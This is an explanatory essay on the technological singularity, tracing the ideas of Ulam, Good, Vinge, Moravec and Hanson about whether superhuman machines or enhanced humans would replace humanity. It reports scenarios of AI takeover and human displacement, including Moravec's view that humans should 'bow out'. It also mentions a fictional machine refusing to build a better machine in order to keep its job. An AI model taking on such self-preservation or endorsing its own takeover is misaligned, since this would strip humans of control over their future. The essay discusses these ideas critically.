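# The technological singularity and whether humanity would be replaced by its own descendants

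## What the singularity hypothesis says, and what replacement could mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point in history at which minds more capable than human ones drive technical progress, and after which human affairs can no longer go on as before. Those minds might be machines, people with altered brains or bodies, or copies of human brains running on computers. In each case, the leading role on Earth would pass from present-day humans to another kind of mind, a change called succession. Writers have disagreed for decades over whether these successors would replace humanity or be its next generation, and much of the disagreement comes from using words that have several meanings.

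The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computing, died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In that memoir, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam reported nothing more of the conversation. The sentence is his paraphrase, although he puts another remark of von Neumann's in quotation marks just before it, and nobody can now say how much of the wording is von Neumann's. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called his first draft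 tentative and said he had written it in haste to meet a deadline.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere, as 1/x does at zero. On the next page Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. This technique cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. So the remark, which does not mention thinking machines, probably meant that the present trend leads to a point where it can no longer be used to predict what happens.

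The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would then never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

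The first round of the loop follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. It is still an open question whether people can build the first such machine, and whether each round would bring enough improvement to keep the loop going.

Good's argument for the first point was about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, because people can make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth its cost, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He had reasoned the same way in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he wrote that the hard part would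 be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good had no data to support these prices, and he was open about how much of his work was speculation.

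On the second point, Muehlhauser (2012) cites the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that AI will lead to an explosion if its makers produce it by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. This is also a better answer to Bowden than the one about cost, because parents make minds roughly as able as their own but have no easy way to improve the process so that it yields more able ones. Forethought's later *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by how much of the loop AI has to drive. The first type needs only software improvements, the second also needs better chip technology, and the third needs AI-driven chip production as well.

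Good considered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself instead, gradually adding new equipment until it had changed beyond recognition. He did not ask whether the original machine would then have survived or been gradually replaced, a question people also face about their own successors.

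The docility condition deserves more attention, since people who quote Good's argument almost always leave it out, as the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition is strange because Good assumed that humans would learn from the machine how to control it, yet the machine would have to be docile before they had learnt. He came nearest to explaining how this could happen in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote there that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not explain how to do that. In the 1965 paper, he put the value of an ultraintelligent machine to the world at perhaps a million times that of the economist J. M. Keynes,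 but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

### Three claims with one name

By the 2000s, "singularity" covered several ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguished three of them and described a core and a strong version of each.

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds itself up, so people who judge the future by their own past underestimate how much will change. The strong version holds that the acceleration follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given invention will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

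The intelligence explosion is Good's loop, though Yudkowsky states it more broadly to include people with computer interfaces in their brains, who could use their improved intelligence to design the next interface. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. With an average of 0.9, the chain would die out after about ten improvements in all, while with an average above one it would keep growing until it met a physical limit.

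Another version of the hypothesis describes a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Humans have been the cleverest minds on the planet for some hundred thousand years, and on this view the future becomes stranger than most science fiction once that ends. The strong version holds that the future becomes wholly unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being as clever as that mind. Yudkowsky attributes this claim to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who said the human era would end with the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky also takes the claim to be the original meaning of "singularity". Ulam's memoir is older, however, and its one sentence on the subject combines acceleration with a break in human affairs.

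The three claims support one another in their core versions but contradict one another in their strong versions. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The forecast assumes a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would have broken, and it describes a world that the horizon claim says we cannot predict. Yudkowsky complains that people miss these contradictions because they mix the three claims together.

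The strong horizon claim looks the weakest of them. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally strong player could predict. Yet a beginner who cannot predict a single move can predict that Deep Blue will win, if the beginner knows the machine's aim. That aim is easy to know in chess, but the aims of a successor to humanity may be uncertain.

These claims have different implications for who comes after us. Change could keep accelerating for a long time with ordinary humans still in the lead. An intelligence explosion would introduce a new kind of mind that could succeed us. If the horizon claim is true, even in its core form, there are limits to what anyone can promise about what that mind would value.

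### Who might come after, and in what sense they would be ours

There are three main candidates for the descendants that might replace humanity. Machine successors are artificial minds that engineers build separately from any human being, as in Good's main argument. Modified humans are people who have changed themselves or their children through implants, genetic selection or other enhancement. An emulation, or upload, is a working copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer.

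Good also touched on the other two candidates. He wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive advance would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way through it. He thought it more likely that there was no ceiling. In 1965 he estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars a neuron, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. This is close to emulation, but he did not mention copying a particular person and their memories.

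*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the volume edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart in which Muehlhauser's chapter appeared, uses a coarser division. One part covers a singularity of artificial superintelligence, and another covers a singularity of posthuman superintelligence, reached through human enhancement. A posthuman is a being with capacities far beyond those of any present-day human. Emulations fit this division badly because they run as software, like machine successors, but each is copied from a particular person. A merger, in which brains and computers gradually join into one mind, also crosses the boundary between the two categories, but more slowly.

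Whether any of these heirs would be a descendant depends on what counts as descent. The plainest sense is genetic, and modified humans would qualify unless little of the original genome remained. A second sense is the continuity of a person's mind, since an uploaded person remembers being the one who was scanned. A third is the inheritance of culture, meaning language, science, stories and moral ideas. Machine successors could be descendants only in this third sense, and Good already pictured the first of them learning from human teachers much as a child does.

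Families can pass on their culture and their genes separately. An adopted child may take on its adoptive parents' whole culture and none of their genes, while a child given up at birth may inherit its birth parents' genes and none of their culture. No child continues its parents' own lives, so someone who objects that a machine successor would not be *us* is holding it to a standard that people don't apply to their own grandchildren.

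Machines could overtake humans without replacing them, leaving humans alive and still in charge. Turing described such a case in 1951, in a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. He wrote that machines might think better than we do, and that even if we kept them subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

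Humans could be replaced in the sense that they are no longer in charge, and Good came to expect this. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good wrote that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Good's 1965 paper had opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but by then he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". Losing control is separate from dying out, because humans without control might live on in comfort, as pets do, and a species in full control of its affairs could still die out by having no children.

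We could also lose what we value even if humans survive and stay in control. Just before the sentence about the singularity, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that humanity's interests may change, that present curiosities in science may cease, and that quite different things may occupy people's minds. In that future, no machine has taken over and the people are our genetic descendants, but a mathematician like von Neumann might still feel that nothing he valued had survived.

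### A world in 2200

Suppose that in 2200 no biological human is alive, but several billion minds run on computers, and every one of them remembers a human childhood. The history is recorded and undisputed. Over several generations, people chose to have their brains scanned, and no one forced them. The scan destroyed the brain, and the emulation that started up afterwards had the person's memories and temperament. The emulations run their own affairs, speak the old languages and play the old music, but they no longer raise children.

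A taxonomist reading this record concludes that *Homo sapiens* is extinct and that humanity has therefore been replaced, however pleasantly it happened. A believer in uploading concludes that nobody died and that humanity has survived in a different physical form, because he thinks a person goes wherever their memories and character go. A sceptic about copying answers that the childhoods the minds of 2200 remember, wrongly, as their own were real but happened to other people, who died under the scanner.

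A historian thinks that dispute is irrelevant. She says that each generation has always left the world to another, and that these heirs have kept the languages and the music, which many human grandchildren don't. A father of four agrees with all of this but still calls it replacement, because he most wanted the raising of children to continue.

They all have the same facts. Of the three senses of replacement, only extinction can be settled from the record. We can't tell whether humans lost control until we decide who the emulations are. Someone who believes in uploading says that humans never lost control, because the same people are still in charge, while a sceptic says that everyone who once had it is dead. Whether what we value has been replaced depends on who is asking.

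Some of them might change their view if the record were different. Suppose the archive showed that engineers had composed the memories and that nobody had lived those childhoods. The historian could keep her position, but the believer in uploading would have to change sides, because these minds would have no earlier life to continue.

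## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, contributed a paper to VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether this could be prevented and, if not, whether people could guide events to survive. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary technical progress, which without such minds would produce a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

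Vinge named four ways superhuman minds might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely joined to their computers that we could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Only the first route leads to machine successors, because in the other three people are part of whatever succeeds them. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive, but by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, only the biological route would remain.

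Vinge compared what would follow to the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and they would start Good's loop. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

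The analogy is more about who would be in charge than about who would survive. Rabbits and robins are still here and many other species are not, but none of them had any say in whether they survived. The analogy also leaves open whether a superhuman mind would be our descendant or something more like a cousin, since humans descend from some of the animals they surpassed but not from chimpanzees. Much of the rest of Vinge's essay is about whether we could arrange to be the ancestors of such a mind.

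Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the singularity if it was possible. He wrote that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He offered no evidence for this beyond the size of the advantage, and he did not consider whether governments that shared this fear might agree to inspect one another. He also doubted that people could keep superhuman minds safely confined.

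### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year in about half a minute. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He thought the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the future.

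The distinction also applies to emulations, which are missing from his four routes. In an email discussion of his ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge said that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity. Uploaded people would seem superhuman to outsiders but would not become much greater within themselves, and even if immortal they would stay within the limits of the original blueprint. Weakly superhuman beings therefore have a better claim to be our descendants than strongly superhuman ones. If copying preserves a person at all, an emulation of your grandmother that thinks a thousand times faster has a good claim to be your grandmother, but that claim is harder to make once someone has rewired her.

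Vinge thought the physical extinction of humanity was possible, but he wasn't sure it was the most frightening outcome. He thought a posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components of larger minds or as controllers for machines. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like, yet so single-mindedly dedicated to their task that they would have been put in a mental hospital in 1993. These creatures might be the closest thing left to humans, which would make them our descendants of a sort.

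Vinge could suggest only one protection against such treatment, a rule he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He admitted most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior party gains. He couldn't find where Good had written it and asked readers for help.

### Intelligence amplification

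People who talked about creating superhuman minds usually imagined an AI project, and Vinge thought they were overlooking an alternative, which he called intelligence amplification (IA). He counted every improvement in our ability to get and share information as amplification. It was already happening, mostly without its developers recognising it. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

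He thought amplification was very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. Amplification adds to a working mind, while an AI project has to work out what we are and then build machines that are all of that. As a precedent, he cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive life based on growing crystals. This is an odd precedent for a hopeful argument, because if Cairns-Smith was right, biological life spread across the planet and the crystal-based life died out.

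Some of the projects he proposed were modest, such as opening chess tournaments to teams of a person and a computer. He thought this could have the same effect on intelligence amplification as admitting computers had on AI. He also wanted researchers to treat the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and thought it might bring about the singularity before anything else on his list. He believed computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a network of discussion groups where system administrators helped one another.

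Vinge's more radical proposals involved linking brains directly to computers. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but adding a new channel that fast to a fully developed brain seemed vastly harder. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would develop with electrodes already in place. In the long run, this might produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

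Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, since it would let people take part in what came next. By the end of his list he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might provide more options. He worried that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He credited this point to an informal reviewer in the symposium paper, but gave no attribution in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine Whole Earth Review. He also worried that humans had evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one based on "fang and talon".

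The worry about an elite is the more convincing. The first people to amplify themselves could use their advantage to get the next improvement first, leaving everyone else to face superhuman minds with ordinary human ambitions. The argument from evolution is weaker because evolution also gave people affection for their children, their parents and sometimes strangers. A mind built from scratch would lack that affection too, unless its designers knew how to put it in, and on Vinge's account those designers would be racing one another.

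### Humans as their own successors

Near the end of the essay, Vinge asked what people should want if they could have whatever singularity they liked. His answer was that humans "would become their own successors", so that knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice that came with the change. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might even appear to be masters of godlike slaves. People could live for as long as they could make the universe last.

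This future still troubled Vinge, even though nobody in it has to die to make room for a successor. Immortality would not be worth having for a mind that stays at the same capacity, because after a few thousand years, he thought, it would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To go on living, the mind has to grow. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it was originally, once it had grown enough and looked back. The later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. So even a person who never dies would see a new life grow out of the old one, as in Cairns-Smith's theory.

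Vinge made the point more personally in his 1998 written replies to critics. He could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but to live for a million he would have to become something much greater than he was. He did not object to this, and said only that the goal was "not quite what it might have seemed in the past".

Vinge was also troubled by what would happen to the boundaries between people. Strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate far faster than speech allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. His earlier novel *Marooned in Realtime* explored this theme through characters who sleep through the singularity and wake to a world without people. In Finney's (1998) reading, people had acquired technology that worked like telepathy and had joined into a group mind, and AI does not seem to have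 caused their disappearance.

Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly. He consoled himself that much of what we value need never be lost, such as knowledge, memory and thought. One might expect a mathematician to choose these examples, but they would offer little comfort to someone who most valued being a particular person among other particular people.

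A short 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies is more cheerful. Bacteria compete, but they also swap genes, so even the losers contribute to later solutions. When companies fail, their knowledge often carries on elsewhere, and very few of the people in them die. Vinge thought posthuman minds with weak boundaries might compete in the same way, in a world that was frightening but not necessarily cruel. The company comparison is less reassuring for people, though, because in Vinge's future they would be in the position of the failed company. Its staff and patents may prosper under new owners, but the company itself no longer exists.

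### Whether amplification avoids replacement

Suppose a woman amplifies her mind so that its capacity doubles every century, and she never erases anything. After the first century, half of her mind is new, and her friends still recognise her easily. After ten centuries, her original mind makes up less than a thousandth of the whole. She has not died, and she chose every step. But if the additions brought new desires, her original desires may now have almost no influence on what she does, and she would have lost control of her life to a being that grew out of her.

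Growing up is a similar process, and nobody says that a forty-year-old has replaced the child she once was. In one of the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged in 1998, Vinge preferred a more extreme comparison, the change from a fertilised egg to a child. Someone might argue that the child is an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that he found it hard to see amplification as "us" moving on to better things. A six-year-old, unlike an embryo, has plans that could be lost, though the adult may remember them and even carry some of them out. We have plans too, but our amplified successors might take as little notice of them as if we, like the embryo, had none.

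For people who refuse amplification, amplified humans would be successors like any others. Vinge offers these people the appearance of being masters, which concedes that they would no longer be masters in fact. His best case is therefore best only for those who accept amplification, and the rest would lose control much as they would to machines.

Vinge argued that competition makes every advance in automation too valuable to give up. If so, the same should apply to removing the human from a team once the human stops helping. In one of his human-computer chess teams, the person might at first supply judgement that the program lacks. If the program improves every year and the person doesn't, the person's most useful contribution will eventually be to accept the program's move. The person could keep up only by improving as fast as the program, and that kind of growth made Vinge doubt whether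 the later being would care about the earlier one.

So amplification probably delays replacement rather than preventing it. The delay is still valuable because people could examine each change before making it and stop if they disliked where it was going. They would not have that choice if someone else's machine overtook them. Over a few lifetimes, the successors would fully be our descendants by continuity of mind, but over a few thousand years they might become more like a people who have inherited a distant ancestor's records. How free anyone would be to stop depends on how strong the competition is, and Vinge thought it was very strong.

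### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea examined more critically. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a group who favored using technology to overcome human limits.

Many of the commentators objected to Vinge's claim that we cannot know what superhuman minds would be like. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He restated his position, saying that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress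 "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued in a post that we might predict our successors to a limited extent, as a butterfly predicts people. The butterfly doesn't understand them, but it avoids them as it avoids other large animals, and its instinct is right about the part of human behaviour that it deals with. Such limited prediction would offer little protection, since the butterfly's instinct doesn't help it when a farmer ploughs up the meadow.

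Vinge had also begun to find a less alien kind of superhuman plausible, one whose self-aware part might be no greater than a human mind, with a vast amount of work happening below awareness. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. If he was right, we might still be able to talk to a strongly superhuman successor, which would make it easier to regard as a descendant.

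Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to Vinge's expectation of very rapid change. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that total computer power might still be too small to make a difference. His reply explains why faster computers had not yet sped up progress much, but it gives no reason to expect the effect to be as large as Vinge thought.

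Vinge answered with a ranking of possible outcomes, though he called betting on them foolish. A very sudden takeoff from networks of many small computers came first, and no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, came second. Amplification, the route by which people might become their own successors, tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its machines as a single organism. Hanson then gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle", and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

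Hanson's complaint was fair about speed, because Vinge did not say in either of his two points how fast anything would happen. But it does not affect Vinge's doubts about the best case, which would be just as serious if the change took ten thousand years. Damien Sullivan, another participant, came closer to addressing those doubts. He argued that companies and markets already do things no single person can grasp, so direct links between brains might add little at that level. But they could change what it means for an individual to be human. People might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest rise in national income.

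### Vinge's later talks

In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. He now defined it as the point where we "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way, which left open whether the successors would be us. He was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk (2007), he thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, since human minds can work without massive connectivity. His host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill us but not yet wise enough to keep us. "About four hours," Vinge said. In this scenario, humans would survive because they were useful to the AIs, but they would have lost control of their future.

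He returned to the speed of the change a year later in *Signs of the singularity* (2008). In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he imagined researchers whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this possibility on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm and on his old analogy with the rise of humans. The worm shows how fast software can spread, but not how fast a mind can improve.

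Most of the 2007 talk was about futures with no singularity, in which programmers never learn to make use of ever more powerful hardware. Vinge described one that ends in nuclear war and another in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. In the happiest, which he called the Golden Age, population declines peacefully, everyone lives well, and research gives people long, youthful lives. Even in that future, he wrote, it seemed reasonable that twenty or fifty thousand years from now the species would at some point "become something greater".

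## Robots as humanity's children, from Hans Moravec to Robin Hanson

Vinge's best hope was that people might become the superhuman minds themselves instead of being replaced by machines. Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no need to avoid being replaced. He expected machines to take over from us and thought of them as our children.

### Culture as a second inheritance

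Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that they store this culture in their heads, in libraries and, increasingly, in computers. Our remote ancestors inherited little besides genes, but human culture has become vast, and it has changed ever faster since the invention of movable type. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) paired pictures of a village and a stone axe with pictures of Manhattan and a microprocessor, and wrote in the caption that the modern versions had evolved "much too fast for our biology to have kept up". This mismatch makes people "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", as he put it in the prologue of *Mind Children*. Leithauser (1989) quoted the phrase in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his review for the New Yorker.

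Culture has so far needed people, because it ends if nobody learns it. But each year machines do more of the work of storing and extending it, and Moravec expected them eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec called this a new "genetic takeover", which recalls the theory about crystals that Vinge borrowed from Cairns-Smith. The full title of Moravec's *Human Culture* (1989) describes the takeover as "underway".

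Moravec also thought that having biological children was a poor way to pass on a mind. A person's genes usually survive in her children and relatives, but much of what she has learned dies with her. He thought machines could preserve that knowledge.

People who claim that culture has overtaken genes may mean that it changes faster, which is hard to dispute, or that it can do without them, which has not happened. *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover*, a post on the blog On Memetics, discusses a paper on whether it ever could. (Memes are ideas and habits that people copy from one another.) According to the post, the paper uses the Price equation, a formula for how selection changes the average of a trait, to argue that culture cannot break free of genetic evolution. This is plausible as long as culture lives only in people, since a culture that got rid of them would disappear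 too. Moravec's machines would also carry culture, so an argument about human carriers doesn't settle his case.

Moravec's argument has a larger gap where he moves from cultural inheritance to kinship. In *Robot*, he wrote that intelligent machines "will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values", so we can view them as children of our minds. The argument from culture supports the first two claims, but it does not show that the machines will share our goals, because a pupil can learn everything a teacher knows and still want something else.

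### From cleaning robots to superhuman heirs

Moravec thought robots would retrace the evolution of animal minds. In his essay *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he described four generations of general-purpose robots over about forty years, a schedule he derived from trends in computing power.

The earliest robots would have the abilities of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". If one failed at a job because your kitchen counter was too narrow, you would have to rearrange the kitchen or find new software. Its successor would learn from experience, with built-in programs that reward success and punish failure. It would probably solve the counter problem itself after some false starts. A later model would keep a running simulation of its surroundings, including the people in them. It could rehearse a task before trying it and learn a job by watching someone do it. The last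 of the four would also reason as well as a human. Its owner could give it an instruction as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and from then on robots would design their own successors.

All of this could happen through voluntary choices. People would buy a cleaning robot because they disliked cleaning, and upgrade it because the new one was better. The same reasoning would lead companies to automate the assembly line, then the accounts, and finally the management. Moravec saw that this would cause a problem, because robots don't buy goods. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that no human could afford.

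Moravec's solution was to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. James Albus, an automation specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving all citizens shares in automated industry instead. Moravec liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said that redistribution was the only answer "despite my free-market reflexes", and that he saw no alternative to retirement.

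The human pensioners would stay in charge by voting, a right Moravec did not want robots to have. Designers would build company law into the machines' motives so that robot companies would not want to cheat, and honest companies would join forces against any that went wrong. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, since robots could be made to enjoy the role. But his plan depends on people voting wisely on how to control the companies, and he also expected companies competing for customers to understand human psychology so well that they would steer those same people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

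Moravec thought some humans would want more than retirement. He had described in *Mind Children* how a surgeon might replace a brain piece by piece with a computer, and he thought people changed this way would be too dangerous to have as neighbours. They would have to give up their legal status as humans, including the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to settle in space. He called them ex-humans. In space they would meet ex-companies, research divisions left unsupervised when their parent firms went bankrupt. Both kinds of "Ex" would keep redesigning themselves and trading designs until their origins hardly mattered. Others would probably take the matter and useful thoughts of any that fell behind and use them for their own purposes. Moravec wrote that this might be routine for humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth".

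Leithauser doubted that even the ex-humans would have survived, because humanity might make itself extinct by becoming immortal. He argued that people's hopes and expectations rest on a lifespan of about seventy years, and that they understand *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* because they share the characters' helplessness before death.

Some of Moravec's heirs would be continuous with particular people, and others would be related to us only through culture. The people who never left would have consented to very little. They chose the cleaning robot and perhaps the pension, but not the bankruptcies that would produce the ex-companies. Even someone who had never bought a robot would face the ex-companies.

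### "I don't consider it a demise"

The science fiction writer Charles Platt raised some of these worries with Moravec for Wired magazine in 1995. As Platt recounts in *Superhumanism*, Moravec agreed that his system of laws for robots was unstable, and said that writing those laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He did not expect them to hold forever. He didn't think humanity would last long once the machines in space had outgrown those on Earth and wanted the planet for themselves, though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

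When Platt called this our demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes the previous one extinct. He added that robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were. With enough computing power, they could work out the past atom by atom and run a simulation of everyone in it. They would want to do this, he argued, because they would be as interested in us, their origin, as we are in the origins of life on Earth. But humans kill microbes despite that interest, so a similar interest in us does not guarantee that robots would keep us alive.

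Moravec gave two accounts of how much choice people would have. He first said that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is, and compared himself and his colleagues to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Later in the same conversation, he said that he was only suggesting we give people a choice, and that the market would offer progress rather than force it on anyone. If progress is as unstoppable as the boulder, people can choose only when to buy a robot.

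Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor emeritus of computer science at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, though Platt, who reports the comparison, doesn't give his reasoning. Platt also reports that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific". Vinge, he writes, described Moravec as more extreme than the wildest technological optimists, then quickly explained that he meant this as praise.

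Taken literally, Weizenbaum's comparison is unfair, because Moravec did not want anyone killed and his plan would support every human being from birth. But a book can be dangerous without recommending violence if it teaches readers to see the disappearance of a whole people as a natural advance. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), he wrote that robots could rather quickly "displace us from existence", and that this alarmed him less than it did many others because the robots were "ourselves in more potent form". He then said that we ought to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He was now describing when humanity's end would be proper, as well as predicting it. Elsewhere in the article he hoped that "tame" machines would look after us for a while. But his plan was supposed to pay all of humanity a pension, and people don't normally think that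 pensioners ought to bow out when they stop contributing.

### Hanson's literal version

Moravec called machines our children because they would resemble children in certain ways. Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay and had worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, instead argues that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He makes this argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he credits the phrase "mind children" to Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

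He argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. People who fear AI, he thinks, are treating it as an invasion by a hostile alien civilisation. But human-level AIs do not yet exist as our competitors, and they will come from us. In his view, the instinct to indulge descendants therefore applies to them, and anyone who fights them is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

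This argument needs a definition of "descendant" that is not based on DNA, and Hanson gives one in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. Darwinian selection, in its general form, favours anything that tends to cause similar future things with the same tendency, and those future things are its descendants. Selection on DNA is a special case, and Hanson thinks most human evolution has long been cultural. If you persuade a stranger to adopt your habits, the stranger becomes your descendant in this sense.

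He accepts some odd consequences. If you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, they are technically your descendants, although not valuable ones, because they share little with you and soon stop. A computer virus that copies itself is a better descendant, especially if it can vary its copies, since it may then last longer. A novel that inspires similar novels also has descendants, but it depends on people to reproduce far more than they depend on it.

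Since almost anything can be a descendant, Hanson needs a way to choose among them. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of your features, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will do very well by this standard because they are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can inherit.

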